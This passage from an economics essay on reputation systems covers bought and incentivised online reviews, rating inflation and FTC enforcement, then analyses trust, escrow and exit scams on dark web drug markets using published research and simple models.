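Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of these products' reviews. It seems to have picked the right ones, since most had five stars, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon deleted the reviews, the seller of the $25 product had probably made the three extra sales needed to cover the cost of each review.

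Deleting bought reviews also removes only what the seller paid for, but to deter sellers, the penalty must exceed their profit. He and colleagues saw no sign that Amazon was banning these sellers or moving their products down in search results, penalties they think could make buying reviews highly unprofitable. Like the judge at the fairs who could sell clean reports to cheats, Amazon has a reason to be lenient, because it collects a commission on the extra sales. But it also loses money if disappointed buyers stop shopping there, as Nosko and Tadelis found on eBay. He and colleagues leave open whether Amazon was weighing the commissions against the lost buyers or simply doing too little.

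### Paying for an honest rating

A seller can also pay for a rating without requiring that it be favourable. Suppose that a favourable rating increases the seller's later profits by 3 and an unfavourable one reduces them by 2. Suppose also that buyers rate a good product favourably 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 30 per cent. The table shows sellers' average gain from paying 1 for a rating they would not otherwise have received.

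| What the seller pays for | Good product | Poor product |
|---|---|---|
| An honest rating | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| A favourable rating | 2 | 2 |

If a seller offers to pay for an honest rating, buyers can infer that the product is probably good, because the seller of a bad product would not make that offer. Buyers learn nothing from an offer to pay for a favourable rating, since sellers of good and bad products would both make it.

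Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), in *Buying reputation as a signal of quality*, tested this idea on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace that let sellers reward buyers for feedback. As the theory predicts, sellers offered rewards mainly for high-quality products, especially those without established feedback. The rewards increased sales by 36 per cent.

But buyers may be kinder to a seller who has given them something, even if the seller didn't ask for a good rating. *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* reports an experiment on eBay in which sellers offered buyers a rebate for leaving feedback. Larger rebates barely increased the chance that a buyer would leave feedback. But when the item arrived slowly, buyers who had been offered a rebate were significantly less likely to leave a negative rating. If gratitude led half of the disappointed buyers in the example to leave favourable ratings instead, the seller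 of the poor product would gain 0.25 by paying, and the offer would no longer signal a good product.

Between April 2014 and May 2016, Airbnb itself paid for reviews. It randomly selected listings that had no reviews and offered their guests a $25 coupon for writing one. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) found that the coupons produced more reviews and that these were more negative on average. This fits the evidence from eBay that many dissatisfied buyers leave no review unless given a reason to. Yet the coupons did not change how many nights the selected listings sold or improve measures of the quality of later stays.

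One likely reason is that Airbnb showed an average score only after three reviews, as *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), an earlier version of the study, explains. A single extra review therefore gave later guests something to read but no stars to compare. The coupons also could not act as a signal, because Airbnb chose the listings by chance and hosts had no say. The experiment measured only the value of the additional reviews, whereas the increase on Taobao also included whatever buyers inferred from a seller's willingness to pay for them. (Sellers on Taobao may also have promoted the same products in other ways, which would make the rewards look more effective than they were.)

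### Revealing both reviews at once

Hosts and guests on Airbnb rate each other, so a guest who complained could once expect the host to read the complaint and leave a bad review in return. In May 2014 Airbnb began an experiment to prevent this. It continued to publish some reviews as soon as they were submitted, while in a second group it hid any review until both host and guest had submitted one or 14 days had passed since checkout.

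*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that temporarily hiding each side's review from the other on Airbnb led people to write more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other person had written. Hosts and guests retaliated less and also returned fewer favours, so ratings fell. The same rule had increased trade in the laboratory experiment by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, but on Airbnb it did not reduce adverse selection, in which guests keep booking poor listings because they cannot tell them from good ones.

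If hosts cannot see a guest's review before writing their own, they cannot use theirs to punish a bad review or reward a good one. But hiding the review does not affect guests who leave five stars because they liked the host and would feel bad about harming them.

### How kindness inflates a scale

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain part of the rise. For one marketplace, where clients hire freelancers, an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise to clients applying lower standards.

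In their model, clients dislike giving a bad rating because it harms the person they rate, and what counts as bad depends on the ratings other people receive. Suppose clients' honest ratings of ten freelancers would be five stars for three of them, four stars for four, three stars for two and two stars for one, an average of 3.9. Clients will add one star, but no more, if their honest rating would be below the current average.

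| | Five stars | Four stars | Three stars | Two stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.9 |
| After the first adjustment | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| After the second adjustment | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |

At first, only clients who would have given two or three stars add a star. This raises the average to 4.2, which makes four stars look like a criticism, so clients who would have given four stars give five. Seven of the ten freelancers now have the top rating, though nobody's work has improved. A new client can no longer tell the three best from the four who are good, and one of the three best could put in less effort without losing a star. The worst freelancer still has a visibly lower rating, so inflated ratings can continue to deter serious failures after they stop rewarding excellent work.

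Filippas and colleagues point out that ratings deter freelancers only because they can do harm. But the more a bad rating harms a freelancer, the less willing clients are to give one. In the model of the Champagne fairs, merchants complained because the judge awarded them more than the complaint cost, but a client who leaves a bad rating feels uncomfortable and gets nothing in return. The benefit goes to clients who might hire the freelancer later.

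Keeping ratings private can reduce inflation. When the freelance marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback that it did not publish, clients were candid. When it suddenly made the new scores public, the scores began to inflate. A platform can still use scores it doesn't publish. Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms use reputation data to help struggling users improve and to remove bad ones. Clients then have to trust the platform to do this, because they cannot check the scores themselves.

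### Reviews that machines write

Language models can now write a plausible review in seconds. How much this helps a dishonest seller depends on whether reviewers have to buy the product first. In the Facebook groups, most sellers paid nothing for the writing itself. The $19.37 in the example covered the product, tax and fees, so a machine-written review would cost the same. On a site that doesn't require a purchase, a seller could use a language model to post hundreds of reviews for almost nothing, if the site did not detect the accounts.

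Language models also make fake reviews harder to recognise from the text. In 2021 He and colleagues could still say that Amazon was more likely to filter out reviews by bots or by low-paid foreign workers with limited English. The pattern of who reviews which products is a more durable clue. Sellers who recruit from the same groups end up with many of the same reviewers, so their products form clusters. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* uses these clusters to identify products with bought reviews. Rewriting the reviews leaves the links between products unchanged. To avoid these links, a seller would have to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers, or create many accounts with believable histories.

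### Public penalties for false reviews

Governments began to act before language models became common. In February 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against a weight-loss supplement company over fake reviews on Amazon. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) then prohibited businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and having certain insiders write reviews without disclosing their connection. Culp and Freitas, in *The FTC Cracks Down on Fake Reviews with New Rule*, add that a company may not pass off a review site it controls as independent. According to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning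 fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), the rule also covers AI-generated fake reviews.

The rule distinguishes between payments in much the same way as the example based on Taobao, since the main offence is paying for a favourable review. *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* (2026), the law firm Benesch's advice to clients, recommends that companies eliminate incentives that depend on a review's content and clearly disclose any others.

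Businesses that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties, which had risen to as much as $53,088 per violation by late 2025. If a bought review for the $25 product leads to four extra sales, the seller makes a profit of about $12.60. A chance of roughly one in 4,200 of paying the maximum penalty would cancel that profit on average. But the FTC has to find the seller and collect the money. The researchers found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70 per cent of the products in their sample, and 84 per cent of those products had sellers in China. A company with US offices and bank accounts has much more to fear from the FTC than a seller in Shenzhen who can close an Amazon account and withdraw the money.

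Enforcement began slowly. The rule took effect in October 2024, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025 as the first public enforcement action under it. Such letters are not findings that a company broke the law, as Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes. By April 2026, according to Benesch, the FTC was giving the rule priority, demanding replies within days and examining company-wide policies as well as individual posts. In May 2026, National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* described an "age of enforcement" in which the FTC could go straight to federal court to seek penalties. Ten letters are very few compared with the millions of products in the Facebook groups, and they are little evidence of whether sellers now buy fewer reviews.

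Online ratings began as a way to deter cheating in sales too small to be worth a lawsuit. They still serve that purpose, since no buyer will sue over a bad $25 product and the FTC does not settle such disputes. The FTC tries to keep the ratings honest so that buyers can avoid bad sellers themselves. This is an efficient use of a court, because one penalty can protect thousands of small purchases that would never reach one. But with the FTC policing ratings, a marketplace where they are useful is no longer clear evidence that reputation works without a court.

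It is less clear how much marketplaces need help from the law. Amazon can see who reviews what, delete reviews and decide which products appear first in a search, all without having to find a seller in Shenzhen. If it used those powers quickly enough to make fake reviews unprofitable, there would be little need for legal enforcement on its site. The law matters more where a marketplace gains from the extra sales that fake reviews bring, or where the seller runs the review site. Whoever runs the site then has a reason to tolerate fake reviews, and someone with power over them has to change that incentive.

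## Illegal drug markets on the dark web

Amazon has to obey courts and regulators, even if some of its sellers are hard to reach. The operators of illegal drug markets on the dark web try to evade both. The dark web is a part of the internet that people can reach only with software that hides their location. Customers of these markets use invented names and pay in cryptocurrency, digital money that doesn't pass through a bank. A buyer whose parcel never arrives can't sue, and the seller or the operator may vanish with the money. Yet drug sales in cryptocurrency reached nearly $2.4 billion in 2024, according to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam Amid Increasingly Unstable Western Darknet Marketplace*.

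### What the operators provide

The first large site, Silk Road, opened in January 2011 and looked much like eBay. It initially charged a commission of 6.23 per cent on each sale. Silk Road and its successors have used several methods to prevent cheating, but none stops all of it.

| Device | Cheating it is meant to deter | Cheating that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Sellers send nothing or send poor goods | Sellers cheat just before they quit |
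| Escrow | Sellers keep the payment and send nothing | Buyers deny that a parcel arrived, or the operator takes the money |
| Deposits from sellers | Sellers cheat and return under a new name | The operator keeps the deposits |
| Staff who settle disputes | Buyers make false complaints, or sellers refuse fair ones | Staff take bribes or believe the wrong side |
| Forums | Sellers cheat on one site after another | Sellers praise themselves or slander rivals |

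Suppose, as in the eBay example, that a buyer pays 8 for an item worth 5 to the seller. With escrow, a seller who doesn't send the item isn't paid, even on a last sale. But a buyer who falsely denies delivery may keep the item and get a refund. The staff must then decide whom to believe without having seen the parcel.

Sellers with good reputations often ask for payment before delivery, which protects them from false complaints and from losing money that the operator holds. Only their reputation can then keep them honest. *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour* (Andrei and Veltri, 2025) studied AlphaBay, one of the largest of these sites, which operated from 2014 to 2017. It found less fraud where sellers used escrow, had better ratings or had been on the site longer, and more fraud where product descriptions were long and enthusiastic. Some of the difference probably arises because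 sellers who plan to cheat avoid escrow.

### How often buyers complain

Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, analysed ratings of 1.57 million drug sales on five sites between 2011 and 2016. Depending on the site, 94.5 to 96.9 per cent of ratings were positive and 1.2 to 2.9 per cent were negative, compared with 0.3 per cent negative in Cabral and Hortaçsu's eBay sample.

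They also sorted 32,574 negative ratings from four of the sites by their text. About 60 per cent concerned delivery, 29 per cent scams and 7 per cent the quality of the drugs. Complaints of scams therefore made up about 0.7 per cent of rated sales. Cheating could be more common than that, because a seller who sent nothing can blame the post or customs. But even if every delivery complaint were counted as cheating, the share would be about 2.2 per cent.

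Street dealers seem to cheat more often than dark web sellers. When undercover American police bought drugs on the street between 1981 and 2003, laboratory tests showed that 8.2 per cent of heroin purchases and 7.2 per cent of cocaine purchases were rip-offs. Online, 0.9 to 3.2 per cent of heroin ratings and 1.4 to 3.8 per cent of cocaine ratings were negative. This comparison favours the websites, since most buyers have no access to a laboratory and may give a good rating to a weak or contaminated product. The street purchases are also at least eight years older than the online ratings, and a dealer has less reason to be honest with an unfamiliar customer.

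### What a good name is worth

In *Order without Law*, Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. They concluded that social order in a market doesn't depend on legal institutions or social ties. Their result is good evidence that reputation can reward honesty without a court, but these markets do have their own institution, an operator who runs the ratings and often holds payments.

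Sellers also lose sales after bad ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues compared each seller's sales from month to month and found that if 10 per cent of ratings were negative in one month, sales were about 20 per cent lower in the next. For a seller with 100 sales a month, one more negative rating means about two fewer sales, or 2 per cent. A seller with 1,000 sales also loses about two, or 0.2 per cent, because one rating is a tenth as large a share of the total.

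In the example above, a seller earns 3 from an honest sale, so losing two sales costs 6, while keeping an item instead of sending it saves 5. If the effect of a negative rating lasts only a month, ratings deter this cheating only when at least five in six victims leave one. A longer-lasting effect would make deterrence easier, and sellers with poor ratings were also more likely to leave the site. The margin is still narrow enough to explain why most sites added escrow.

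### What the ratings miss

Researchers copy these sites' pages at intervals and usually estimate sales from the reviews. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) describes several problems with such data. On one site, a single listing could cover several quantities at very different prices, so a review did not show how much the buyer had spent. The data for another site, Hansa, came from 14 snapshots over 694 days, so a seller who arrived, cheated and disappeared between two snapshots could be missing.

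Unlike eBay's customers, drug buyers also have a reason to keep quiet, because the seller needs their delivery address and can publish it in revenge for a complaint. Favourable reviews may come from the sellers themselves. *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* describes dishonest sellers who use false accounts to praise their own goods.

Damaging a rival's rating is also cheap. Cuevas and Christin consider a large seller with an average of 4.99 stars from 742 reviews, whose cheapest item cost $9. A rival who made about 250 purchases and left a one-star review for each would lower the average by a full star, at a cost of roughly $2,300.

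Even so, ratings contain some information about who will last. Cuevas and Christin followed sellers on eight sites between 2011 and 2023. On seven of the sites, an average rating one star higher went with a 33 to 64 per cent lower risk of disappearing at any given time, among sellers with similar revenue. But ratings did not predict which sellers would disappear within the next few months. A seller who plans to take a last round of payments and leave can have an excellent record until the day it happens. (Disappearing isn't proof of cheating, because sellers also retire or get arrested.)

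The ratings also leave out the largest thefts. On Evolution, 1.3 per cent of ratings were negative, one of the lowest shares of the five sites, but in March 2015 its operators closed the site and took the money in escrow. Because the site had closed, the victims could not leave ratings.

### Taking a good name to another site

If a seller's reputation disappeared whenever a site closed, sellers would have little to lose by cheating on a site that seemed likely to close soon. Suppose that each month a seller has a 5 per cent chance of quitting and the site has a one in five chance of closing. If the seller's reputation survives the closure, δ is 0.95 and the seller needs a margin of only 0.26 per sale to stay honest, as in the eBay example. Losing the reputation when the site closes lowers δ to 0.76 and raises the necessary margin to 1.58.

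Sellers can use encryption to keep their identities when they move between sites. A seller publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Only someone with the secret key can produce a signature that matches the published key, so an impostor who copies the seller's name still cannot sign new messages as that seller. According to *Online Black-Markets*, buyers used such signatures to recognise their old sellers on other sites after the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013.

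Sellers who keep their names when they move to a new site mostly have many sales and high ratings, and they do better there than sellers who are new to the trade. Cuevas and Christin found that, on five of the seven sites where they could make the comparison, sellers who had also used the same name elsewhere had a 32 to 41 per cent lower risk of disappearing. Sellers with bad records can escape them by changing names.

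A signature proves who a seller is but doesn't automatically transfer the seller's ratings to a new site. When Evolution vanished, sellers who moved to the other leading site had to start without a rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, found that prices fell by up to 9 per cent on average, and that ratings and prices took about three months to recover. They estimate that sellers whom buyers could identify as good earned $1,650 more a week. The sellers themselves had not changed, so the lost ratings were evidently worth something.

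### When the operator gains by stealing

Escrow protects buyers from sellers by giving the operator their money. Users call it an exit scam when an operator closes the site and keeps what it holds. An operator who intends to steal eventually must choose between doing it now and waiting another week. Let F be a week's fees, E the money the site holds and p the chance that police or hackers close the site in the coming week. Waiting brings in F but puts E at risk, so it pays only if

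**p ≤ F/E**.

Evolution had sales of more than $4 million a week when it closed, and the operators reputedly took more than $12 million. At Silk Road's original rate of commission, another week would have earned them about $250,000. Waiting was therefore worthwhile only if the risk of closure was below 2.1 per cent a week, which would mean expecting about 48 more weeks in business.

Few sites last that long. Bhaskar and colleagues list 83 that had closed, half of them within 110 days of opening. Exit scams ended 37, hackers ended 10 and police shut down 7. Another 24 closed voluntarily, and the remaining 5 closed for unknown reasons.

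A site's safety depends more on how long the operator holds each payment than on the site's size, because the fees and the money in escrow both grow with sales. Evolution's $12 million was about three weeks' sales. If the operators had held only one week's sales, they could have tolerated a weekly risk of about 6 per cent before theft became the better choice. Higher fees or the prospect of growth would also have made them more willing to wait.

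A sudden rush of customers has the opposite effect if the operator doesn't expect it to last. After the FBI closed Silk Road, drug listings on a small rival, Sheep Marketplace, nearly doubled in 13 days. About a month later its operator disappeared with an estimated $6 million, according to *Online Black-Markets*. Users traced the stolen cryptocurrency and published the name of the person they believed had taken it. Another site, Black Market Reloaded, had a similar rush, but its operator announced that it would close and gave people time to withdraw their money. The formula doesn't account for whatever made that operator behave differently.

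In 2025 Abacus Market followed a pattern much like Sheep's. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for investigators, estimates that Abacus had handled $300 million to $400 million in sales since 2021. It was the largest Western dark web market that accepted Bitcoin. On 16 June police seized a competitor, Archetyp, and many of its users moved to Abacus, whose monthly sales reached a record $6.3 million. In late June users began to have trouble withdrawing money. The administrator blamed the new arrivals and an attack on the site, but most users did not believe this explanation. Average daily deposits fell from $230,000 to $13,000, and in early July Abacus went offline.

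TRM Labs considers an exit scam likely but doesn't rule out a secret police seizure. Either way, the fall in deposits shows how suspicion can become self-fulfilling. Users who expect a theft stop depositing money, so the operator would lose few future fees by stealing. If Evolution's fees had fallen as sharply as Abacus's deposits while its operators still held $12 million, the weekly risk they could tolerate would have dropped from 2.1 to about 0.1 per cent.

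Operators can also cheat without leaving, as the judge at the Champagne fairs could by selling clean reports. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025), which models commercial platforms in general, shows that an operator paid by commission may gain by giving some cheats good ratings. Suppose a sale is worth 0.85 to an honest seller and 1 to a cheat, before a commission of 0.5. If the operator rates nine in ten honest sellers as good, it can give the same rating to just under 63 per cent of cheats before honest sellers do worse than cheats and trade collapses. Up to that point, the operator's revenue rises with the share of cheats it rates as good, if accuracy costs nothing.

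### Sharing control of the money

Under multi-signature escrow, the buyer, the seller and the operator each hold a key. Releasing the payment requires any two keys, so the operator can't take it alone. If the operator disappears after a successful sale, the buyer and seller can still release the money together.

This arrangement works less well when the buyer and seller disagree. Suppose the operator has gone and the seller never sent the item. The seller can refuse to sign the refund unless the buyer gives up 3 of the 8 paid. The buyer is better off accepting 5 than leaving all 8 locked, so the seller still profits from cheating. An honest seller faces the same threat from a buyer who has received the goods. While the operator is present, it can settle such disputes, but it can also sell its deciding vote to either side. An operator who secretly runs a seller's account holds two of the three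 keys and can take the buyer's payment without anyone's help.

Multi-signature escrow also makes every order more trouble, to guard against a theft that may never happen. Bhaskar and colleagues found that hardly anyone used it, possibly for this reason. Evolution was the only one of the five sites they studied that claimed to offer it, and its operators still had millions to steal. Abacus offered it too, but also had a central wallet for deposits, and multi-signature escrow doesn't protect money that users leave in such a wallet.

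### What police action changes

Closing a site has done little to stop the trade. Before the FBI shut Silk Road, the leading sites had between 14,000 and 18,000 drug listings, depending on the count for Silk Road, and six months later they had about 32,000. After police closed its successor, Silk Road 2.0, in November 2014, monthly sales on the main sites returned to about $26 million by December. A month after the theft at Evolution, there were slightly more listings than on the day before the site closed. Listings overstate the number of sellers, because one person can advertise on several sites, but *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* also found that trading recovered quickly as users moved elsewhere.

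One reason may be that each buyer risks little. The median price on the five sites was around £40. If there is a 2 per cent chance each week that a site's operators will steal its users' money, and each payment stays in escrow for two weeks, the average loss is about £1.60 an order. Buyers can treat this as another fee. Sellers with several payments in escrow have more to lose, which helps explain why established sellers ask for their money early.

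Police action shortens the operator's horizon because it raises p. The threat of prison also makes waiting less attractive. If Evolution's operators would have paid $12 million to avoid arrest, the weekly risk they could tolerate would have halved, to about 1 per cent. The threat gives operators a reason to leave sooner, and escrow gives them a reason to take the money with them. Seizing one market can also send its customers to the surviving ones, leaving more money there to steal. TRM Labs thinks both effects contributed to the end of Abacus, though this is an inference from the timing.

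Operators may still face prison after they leave the business. Paganini (2026), in *US Sentences Empire Market Co-Creator Over $430 Million Criminal Marketplace*, reports a 40-year prison sentence for helping to run a site that had been offline since 2020. But TRM Labs noted in 2025 that police had not caught the operators of Evolution, who stole their users' money, or those of Agora, who let users withdraw their money before the site closed. If thieves and honest operators are equally likely to be caught, the fear of arrest gives operators no reason to return the money.

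Police now sometimes take over a site secretly to gather evidence against sellers. Users then often assume that the operator has robbed them and carry on trading elsewhere. An operator's reputation becomes less informative because users can't tell a theft from a seizure. Arresting a seller has a more direct effect than closing a site, because the seller can't take their name and customers to another site.

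TRM Labs reports that police pressure has driven buyers towards sellers' own shops and messaging services such as Telegram. A buyer there avoids the risk that a market's operator will steal the payment, but usually gives up independent escrow and a shared record of the seller's past sales. Most of the new Western markets are cheap, insecure sites, and TRM Labs believes their operators set them up only to make a quick profit and disappear.
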